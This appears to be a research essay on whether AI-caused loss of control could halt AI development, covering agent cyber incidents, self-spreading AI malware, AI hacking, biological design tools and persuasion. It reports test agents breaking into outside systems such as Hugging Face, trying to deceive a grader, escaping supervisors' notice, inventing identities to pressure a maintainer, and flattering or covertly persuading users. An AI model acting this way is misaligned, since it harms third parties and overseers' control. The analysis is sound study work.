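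Anthropic has revised its first account. In September it conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's own statements, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It now lists recklessness among the causes, meaning a tendency to keep working at a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic adds that the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find reliably before a model's release.

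Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed all the incidents on a lack of monitoring. That explanation fits Anthropic and AISI, neither of which was watching its tests closely as they ran, but it fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI's technical report, published after Martin spoke, shows that a monitoring tool raised an alert in June and that people decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats that decision as one of several missed warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so the public account of this decision comes from OpenAI alone.

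The two explanations are compatible. The test set-ups explain how agents could reach real systems, and the models' behaviour explains why they did. Whether better tests would solve the problem is still disputed. They should if the set-ups were mostly to blame, but if the behaviour comes from training, it could also appear in ordinary use, where AISI sees no clear sign of it so far.

Even a hundredfold reduction like OpenAI's can leave many incidents when a company runs many agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in ten attacks outside systems during a test, and that ordinary safeguards reduce this to one in a thousand. A company that ran a million such agents would still have a thousand attacks. The real rate in everyday work is probably far lower, since most jobs give an agent much less reason to hack than a hacking test does.

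### How far beyond control were they?

None of these incidents did enough harm to count as the full loss of control that the scenario requires. Stolen credentials, some private data and a few days of emergency work count only as deviations, the mildest of the three degrees of loss of control that Stix and colleagues distinguish.

The closest case was at OpenAI, where staff tried to correct the problem in early July, but the correction lasted about a day. For the next week and a half, agents were active on the internet and inside another company's systems, and the people responsible for them did not know. This was a real loss of control, but it was temporary and local.

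The delays were mostly in detecting the problem and deciding how to respond. Once AISI's staff understood what was happening, they ended every run in less than an hour. OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July, during which the agents read the 956 secrets. Wiener saw this problem with relying on an off switch.

The incidents also show that a system can act beyond its developers' control despite very uneven abilities. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws and organised hundreds of themselves into teams, but they also spent days trying to deceive a grader that did not exist. An expert human hacker might have made the same mistake, but few would have broken into another company to correct it. Whether such models count as AGI depends on the definition, but they did not need sound judgment about their own situation to get beyond their supervisors' control.

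Several things kept the damage small, and some of them were luck. The agents were trying to get test scores, which gave them no reason to destroy anything. Anthropic found no case in which a model had copied itself elsewhere, so ending a run ended the activity. At Hugging Face, most of the attacking agents stopped about a day before the company locked them out. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process shut them down, but could not establish what it was. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

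AI development continued. OpenAI delayed some training runs and Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic had resumed testing under stricter rules by September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

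## Could hacking tools and self-spreading software halt AI development?

Hacking tools and self-spreading software could interrupt AI development, but probably couldn't end it without destroying a great deal of physical equipment. They matter to this scenario because AI systems are already very good at hacking, and people were losing control of self-spreading software long before AI could write it.

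### Why hacking comes first

Hacking often comes first in lists of dangerous AI abilities. After Anthropic released Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" may soon follow, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

One reason is that a computer can check whether an attack has worked, because the attacker's code either runs on the target machine or doesn't. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports this argument from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon thinks automated tools do well when they get such a clear signal of success.

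*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI model can find security flaws in software. The researchers give the model a program and ask it to find a flaw. The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to test for it. Standard software that detects memory errors then separates real flaws from imaginary ones. Using an earlier model, the researchers reported 112 flaws to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

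The targets are also digital, so an AI system can practise on them without a laboratory or robot body, and copies are cheap to run. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and started different copies on different files. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

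Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues say its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company that improves its programming assistant may therefore also make it better at hacking, so the first dangerous hacking tool could be a general-purpose model.

### The narrow AI virus

Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a "narrow AI virus", a self-spreading program with some elements of AI. It can adapt to many kinds of hardware, and it might surpass people at finding software flaws or writing deceptive emails. But it has no general intelligence and can't improve itself. For example, it could read a victim's correspondence and send a colleague a message in the same style, with an infected file presented as the new version of an article.

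To cause a global catastrophe, such a virus would have to infect hardware that is found all over the world or that can act anywhere in it. The number of machines it needs depends on how much damage each one can do. A few nuclear weapon control systems might be enough, but it would have to infect an enormous number of household devices.

The damage could also be indirect. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that power generation, transport and food production increasingly depend on computers. If people switched the computers off to stop a virus, they could lose food, heating and medicine. Nuclear plants and dams also become dangerous without constant maintenance. The threat therefore grows as more of the economy becomes automated, even if viruses become no more sophisticated.

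The size of today's AI models is an obstacle to this kind of virus. The strongest open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need several specialised chips, so most infected machines couldn't run one. A virus could instead leave a small program on each machine and control those programs from a model running on a stolen server, but defenders could then disrupt the outbreak by finding the server. A smaller model would fit on more machines but would probably be a worse hacker. This obstacle will shrink if small models keep improving.

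### When an outbreak grows

An outbreak grows when each copy of the software makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and let r be the daily rate at which defenders remove copies. A copy then lasts 1/r days on average, and during that time it makes

R = b / r

new copies. The outbreak grows if R is greater than 1 and shrinks if R is less than 1.

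Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.5 and r is 0.4. The average copy lasts 2.5 days and makes 1.25 new ones. The outbreak grows at a rate of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 per day, so it doubles in about seven days. A thousand copies become about 20,000 in a month.

If defenders raise the removal rate to 0.6, the average copy makes only 0.83 new ones. The outbreak then shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per day, halving about every seven days, and after a month only about 50 of the thousand copies remain. Defenders can stop the outbreak without catching every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the software makes them.

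Patching, or installing a repair for a software flaw, lowers b because it leaves fewer machines for the virus to infect. In the original example, protecting a fifth of the vulnerable machines reduces b from 0.5 to 0.4 and stops the growth, as long as the virus picks its targets at random. If R were 10, people would have to protect nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines to stop it.

This works only if people have time to respond. In 2003 the number of machines infected by Slammer, a worm (a program that spreads between computers without any action by their users), initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes. It exploited only one flaw, so people could stop its spread by patching that flaw or blocking its traffic. An adaptive virus could look for another flaw that would let it infect patched machines. To stop it for good,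 people would have to find and fix flaws faster than the virus could exploit them.

### The Morris worm and NotPetya

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms on 2 November 1988. He did not design it to destroy anything. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake the result, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

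The worm had no intelligence, but Morris lost control of it, and it reached perhaps 6,000 computers, around a tenth of the internet at the time. A friend of his sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late to help. University programmers worked out their own defences, and most sites recovered within days. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

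NotPetya did far more damage in June 2017. The attack began with an infected update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. Inside a company's network, the worm spread by itself using stolen passwords and a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. The US and British governments blamed Russia's military for the attack.

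The worm spread abroad through multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and even hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. It therefore probably spread further than the attackers intended, though they may not have cared. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, about seven times the threshold Stix and colleagues set for bounded loss of control.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took about ten days. NotPetya had wiped nearly every copy of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network, but one copy in Ghana survived by luck, because a power cut had taken it offline. Some other companies needed months to recover fully.

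### AI hacking in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as able to surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to large technology firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to repair their systems before others had models of similar ability. In October, it set up three tiers of access to its strongest models for security professionals who qualify.

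*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a complete working attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this ability on flaws in an older version of Firefox. Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

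The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Exploiting flaws is a different skill, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the model's results on public tests and concluded that it was a major advance in that skill. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks on ExploitGym, the test that later led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, so Anthropic's lead was not large.

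Newer models have gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

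The simulated network had no security staff to notice the intruder, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks.

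AI might also weaken cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and proves where it came from. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, has warned that advances in AI could threaten current encryption standards. Large technology companies are urging organisations to move to stronger protection sooner. Even without AI, people have found serious weaknesses in systems that experts had studied for years. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break one version of Rainbow, a finalist for a US digital signature standard, in about a weekend. The US standards agency did not select Rainbow.

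An attack on a widely used digital signature system would be much more serious. Computers check these signatures to confirm that a software update comes from its maker. If attackers could forge the signatures, they might be able to send a virus disguised as an official update to many kinds of machine, without finding a separate flaw in each.

Criminals and governments already use AI to attack real targets. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step, which security professionals originally built to test their own defences. They combine it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to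 Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world.

Artex, the most prominent of these programs, shows how hard it is to recall a tool. It came out in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers rather than attackers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so these campaigns are misuse rather than loss of control.

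The NCSC says that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, and their tools are easy to detect. This is reassuring, but the agency can't count attacks that nobody has noticed, and it warns that future tools may be stealthier. Many organisations also don't follow its advice. Even state-sponsored hackers often get in through flaws that their victims could already have patched, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

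### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Carlini and colleagues compare this with fuzzers, programs that feed random data into other software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now an important part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before releasing their software, but they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous".

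The NCSC also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, if they invest in using it. Defenders own the systems under attack, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. By late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the company had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and to its knowledge developers had patched 97 of them, about 6%. Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details.

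Developers have since become faster at patching flaws. In the autumn, the team behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in a month. But users still have to install the patches, and a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview can turn such a flaw into a working attack, so users who are slow to install a patch may be in more danger after its release than before.

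Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they lose little if their AI makes a mistake and an attack fails. Defenders risk more, since a faulty patch or a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to approve each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

Safeguards on commercial models can also put defenders at a disadvantage. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of its July break-in, commercial AI services blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The company had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Willison argues that such restrictions may make everyone less safe, because attackers can use open-weight models that lack them.

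Restricting a model gives defenders only a short head start. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best private ones, according to KBY Technologies. In 2025 the lag on AISI's internal hacking tests was six to ten months. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of today's strongest models during 2027. A few months is enough to repair the most important software, but probably not enough to replace old equipment in hospitals, factories and power stations.

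Defenders could therefore be worse off for several years, even if AI eventually helps them more than it helps attackers. An adaptive virus would be most dangerous during those years, when capable models would be cheap and many machines would still have unfixed flaws.

### Would an attack stop AI development?

A very successful attack might wipe the computers of every large AI company at once. It would be a huge setback, but much of what the companies lost would survive elsewhere because AI systems are easy to copy. The companies would have some offline backups, thousands of people would still have open-weight models, and researchers would remember how they had built the lost systems.

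Physical damage is harder to repair. In about 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere but did little harm there. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued its programme. An attack that damaged chip factories and power grids worldwide could delay AI for much longer, but it would have to work against many different kinds of equipment, some of which engineers can operate by hand.

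A permanent outbreak might do more to stop AI development than a single attack. Suppose adaptive viruses kept finding flaws faster than people could repair them, so that R stayed above 1 for years. Businesses might take most of their computers off the internet, and AI companies would lose many of the customers who pay for new models. They could still train models in isolated data centres, but with much less money. This could delay AGI by years. AI development would halt only if attackers kept their advantage for decades and no government managed to build networks that the viruses could not enter.

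So far, governments have responded to AI hacking by building more AI, though they might also restrict it. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. If AI were the only way to stop the next outbreak of self-spreading software, governments would have a strong reason to speed up its development.

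## Could tools for biology or persuasion do it?

A biological tool is a more plausible cause of a worldwide disaster than a persuasion tool, because it could help people release something that nobody can take back. Persuasion tools might damage the judgement of whole societies, but most of the effects researchers have measured fade within months, and poor judgement could speed up AI development as easily as stop it.

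Tools for biology and persuasion do harm mainly through the people who use them. A hacking agent can break into a company by itself, but a model that designs proteins has no effect until a scientist makes the protein, and a persuasive chatbot has none until somebody believes it and acts.

### When misuse becomes loss of control

Harm from biology or persuasion tools normally counts as misuse, because the tool does what its user wants. It becomes a loss of control when nobody can withdraw the tool, or undo what people have done with it, in time to prevent serious harm.

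A company can control a tool without controlling its effects. Suppose a terrorist gets help from a company's chatbot and releases a virus. The company still controls the chatbot and can close the terrorist's account the next day, but by then nobody can control the virus. People can also limit the harm from a tool they no longer control. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to write fraudulent letters, nobody can recall the model, but banks can refund the victims and warn everyone else.

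The virus is much the more dangerous of the two, but it fits the scenario only loosely, because what is out of control is a virus rather than an AI system. Such a disaster would be about as likely to stop AI development as one caused by an AI system out of control, but it would have to be prevented very differently, because switching off the chatbot would not stop a virus that was already spreading.

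### Why nobody can recall a pathogen

A disease, like a computer worm, spreads as long as R is above 1. But defenders have far fewer ways to lower R for a disease. They can delete a worm from a machine, repair the flaw it uses or turn the machine off. A pathogen copies itself inside people, and nobody knows everyone who is carrying it. With some diseases, people infect others before they feel ill. Doctors often can't remove the infection and can only treat patients and isolate them until they recover.

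A vaccine is the nearest biological equivalent to a software patch. Companies developed the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, a record, but many countries waited much longer for supplies. Pathogens also mutate, so a vaccine may work less well by the time people receive it.

Scientists have lost control of a virus in this way. In 1995 Australian researchers were testing a rabbit virus for pest control on an island off South Australia. The virus escaped quarantine, reached the mainland and killed millions of rabbits. A strain of human influenza that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared in 1977, probably because of a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, and circulated for another three decades.

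Many engineered pathogens would probably spread too poorly to start a pandemic, but if one did spread well, its makers would have no more power to stop it than anyone else. In 2003 health services stopped SARS after about 8,000 cases, mainly by finding and isolating patients. But smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated worldwide, and the final campaign took about ten years even with a good vaccine.

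### Advice for novices and designs for experts

General-purpose chatbots can explain biology and suggest why an experiment has failed. They might let people with little training do what experts can already do, so the main worry is that more people would be able to cause harm.

Biological design tools are specialised models that propose new sequences of DNA or protein, which scientists write as strings of letters. Developers train a model on a huge number of these strings, much as they train a chatbot on text, and it learns patterns that working sequences share. Scientists can then use it to design new sequences for a property they want and test the results in a laboratory. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used such models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked.

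Biological design tools are most useful to people who already have a laboratory and know what to ask for. The worry is that they might help an expert make something more harmful than anything in nature. Transformer argues that a malicious expert would not need AGI for this, only a model with strong biological abilities. Design tools are some of the clearest examples of powerful AI short of AGI, since many of them can't hold a conversation or plan.

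Biological design tools are also hard to withdraw, because their developers often publish the trained models for other scientists to use. The developers of Evo 2, an open design tool from 2025, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. They had to do this before release because they can't change copies that other people have downloaded.

Such precautions may not last. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen concludes that safeguards built into a model are unstable, because it will always be easier to build a system without them or to remove them from an existing one. He thinks this instability matters more than whether an AI system turns against people. His essay is about superintelligence,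 but his point about safeguards applies to any open-weight model, because such models can be copied and retrained.

He thinks the best reply to his own worry is that people can control things other than the AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for, governments can restrict equipment, and the police can watch dangerous groups. These measures can work even after a tool has spread everywhere, because a design on a screen harms nobody until someone makes it.

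Lack of skill has been another barrier. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific expertise. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and tried to use chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Money and scientific recruits were not enough to produce a catastrophe on that scale. How much AI changes this depends on whether it can supply the missing skill.

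### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

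For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Nobody taught them the methods. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, which was not a significant difference. The group with AI did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

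Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. They also think novices may not know what to ask, or may not notice when a chatbot is wrong. This would explain why models that beat experts on written biology tests gave beginners so little practical help.

The trial was too small to settle the matter, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

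The study's greatest limitation now is its age. Most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the study's last weeks. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. They also did not study experts with design tools, who might be fewer but more dangerous.

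### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how much its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. These thresholds roughly match the worries about novices and experts.

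Throughout 2026 Anthropic has treated its strongest models as past the lower threshold but not the higher one. It reached this conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had good resources. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the higher threshold, "with some uncertainty".

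These judgements are consistent with the novice trial, because they concern newer models and a person with a basic technical background may get more out of a chatbot than a complete beginner. Anthropic also says it "treats" some models as past the lower threshold, which is a decision to take precautions rather than a finding that somebody has made a weapon with one.

Anthropic has reworded the higher threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording described a model that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new wording describes one that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them.

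MCNAIR points out in an outside review that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises in which people test what the model can do, rather than on automated tests. Such exercises are slow, and their results depend on who takes part.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing medical research can apply for access to Mythos. For now, Anthropic could withdraw either one in an afternoon. But if open-weight models are only months behind in biology, as AISI's work suggests they are in general, a model that nobody can withdraw will soon match Anthropic's strongest.

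Even a terrible pandemic would not necessarily end AI development. It would leave the chips and data centres intact, so development would end only if deaths or disorder left survivors unable to resume the work. Governments might restrict biological tools but keep funding the rest of AI, and they would want AI's help to find vaccines.

### Persuasion before AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that persuasion tools might become powerful before AGI. He included chatbots, software that tests which messages work on which people, feeds that choose what people read, and assistants that coach one person on how to win over another. Many of these already existed in some form.

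He gave several reasons to expect progress. Persuading people does not require general intelligence. A computer can learn from millions of conversations, whereas a human propagandist learns slowly from a few campaigns. Language models were improving quickly and had made it cheap to measure people's opinions, so developers could train a system to change those opinions. A tool would not need to be irresistible, because a message that spreads 10% more readily than its rivals could matter a great deal.

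Kokotajlo thought political and religious movements would use persuasion tools to recruit outsiders and strengthen their own members' faith. Larger movements would have more money and data, and therefore better tools, so the world might end up with fewer, more powerful ideologies. People would become worse at working out together what is true, which would make wars more likely and shared problems harder to solve. He compared this with the printing press and radio, which some historians say helped cause religious wars and totalitarian rule.

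But he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so that collective judgement would get worse but not collapse. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend).

The title of Kokotajlo's essay had included the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency". A reader objected that the essay was really about people using AI to gain power over other people. Kokotajlo replied that the phrase had been a mistake, though he thought the word "takeover" could be stretched to cover some cases. He gave an example that he called very unrealistic, in which people use a persuasion tool on themselves as a joke and it convinces them that the universe should contain as many paperclips as possible. They then keep using the tool to make sure they never change their minds.

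The joke points to a serious problem for control, because people persuaded by a tool, unlike the victims of a virus, don't want to undo its effects. They are glad to have learned what they see as the truth. In the more realistic version, people voluntarily use the tools to strengthen beliefs they already hold, and nobody inside the movement wants to stop.

Another reader doubted the change would be so great. The reader argued that people have competed to persuade one another for thousands of years, so the ideas that spread best are probably common already, and better tools would mostly strengthen familiar beliefs. Kokotajlo replied that technology may now change faster than ideas can adapt to it.

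### What the experiments found

Researchers have since tested how well AI persuades people. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. Before and after, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, a conversation of about nine minutes moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move them 15.9 points.

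The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

AI now persuades people better than human experts do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also raised over three times as much money for charity as the canvassers did.

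The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The people they were trying to persuade could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. That difficulty supports Kokotajlo's worry more directly than the size of the effect does, since it suggests that better persuaders won't necessarily bring people closer to the truth.

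AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people in Britain. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. But signing a petition is easy, and the researchers don't know whether AI could persuade people to do something that involves sacrifice or danger.

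All these experiments paid people to have a conversation with a persuasive AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

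After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions differ), or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single open argument with a chatbot moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to four in ten of the people in the secret campaign. Those who probably gave it more openings to raise the subject were no more persuaded, and people noticed that it seemed biased.

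The effects of an open argument also wear off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again, usually about ten months later. If a campaign got one voter in ten to have such a conversation, average opinion would move by 1.29 points at first, but only 0.19 points of that shift would remain ten months later. The initial shift could be enough to win a close election, but the campaign would have to keep talking to people to remake a society.

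This is only partly reassuring, because Velez and colleagues tested one restrained set of instructions on one subject and did not train the model to persuade. People who talk to the same chatbot every day for years might also trust it more than participants in an experiment do. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), most earlier work concerned public policy and used British or American participants. However, Orchinik and Rand found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that a short warning beforehand gave people some protection.

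### Can anyone withdraw a persuasive tool?

A company can change or withdraw its own chatbot, and outsiders can check what it says. Velez and colleagues argue that secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers, so auditors could find it by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

A persuasive open-weight model would be harder to stop. In the 2025 study, researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by generating at least 12 replies at each turn and using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose the one most likely to persuade. The system therefore still depended on a model that OpenAI could switch off, though somebody could presumably replace GPT-4o with an open model.

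Users may also resist losing a tool they like. GPT-4o was notorious for flattering its users, which Transformer describes as arguably a form of emotional manipulation that may have contributed to several suicides. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following year. OpenAI was always able to switch the model off, but users' attachment to it made the decision harder.

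### Manipulating the people in charge

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes propaganda aimed at the public from what he calls "mind-hacking", which uses much stronger manipulation on particular people, such as politicians. He thinks people may be vulnerable to both. A system can collect a lot of data on what sways people, and the data stays useful because human psychology changes little.

Ngo expects propaganda to affect each person less than mind-hacking would, but to be harder to suppress. He thinks its main danger is that it could stir up anger and division that help a dictator take power. He expects governments to ban mind-hacking quickly once they see convincing evidence of it, because powerful people would be the main targets and would want to protect themselves. The manipulating system would also have to behave strangely at some point, so other software might detect it.

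The experiments on persuasion are weak evidence about this danger because they measure average effects on ordinary people. Someone who wanted to start a war might need to deceive only one leader for an hour, and it would not matter if the effect wore off the next day. In AISI's tests, an agent made a crude attempt to manipulate a chosen person by inventing several identities to put pressure on a software maintainer. The maintainer refused, but one failure shows very little about what a better system could do, and researchers cannot test mind-hacking on real heads of government.

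### Why bad judgement might speed up AI

If persuasion tools did damage collective judgement, AI development might go faster. To stop it deliberately, people would have to recognise a danger, agree on what to do and keep to the agreement for years, which is harder when they can't agree on the facts. Kokotajlo's chief concern was that society would be worse at noticing and solving the problems of AI, and so might pass the point of no return sooner.

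The companies that build persuasive AI also have a stake in the result. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their work on expert persuaders that AI suppliers could gain power, since they decide which positions their models argue for. A company could use that power to oppose limits on its own industry. The results on secret persuasion suggest that it would have trouble doing this unnoticed. But it could still sell persuasion openly to advertisers and campaigns and spend the profits on better models.

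Opponents of AI could use the same tools to frighten the public into demanding a ban, whether or not the evidence justified one. But a ban based on persuasion alone would be fragile, because the other side would keep arguing and the effects of each campaign would fade. Campaigners would also have to win over several rival governments at once, so persuasion could more easily delay AI in one country than halt it everywhere.

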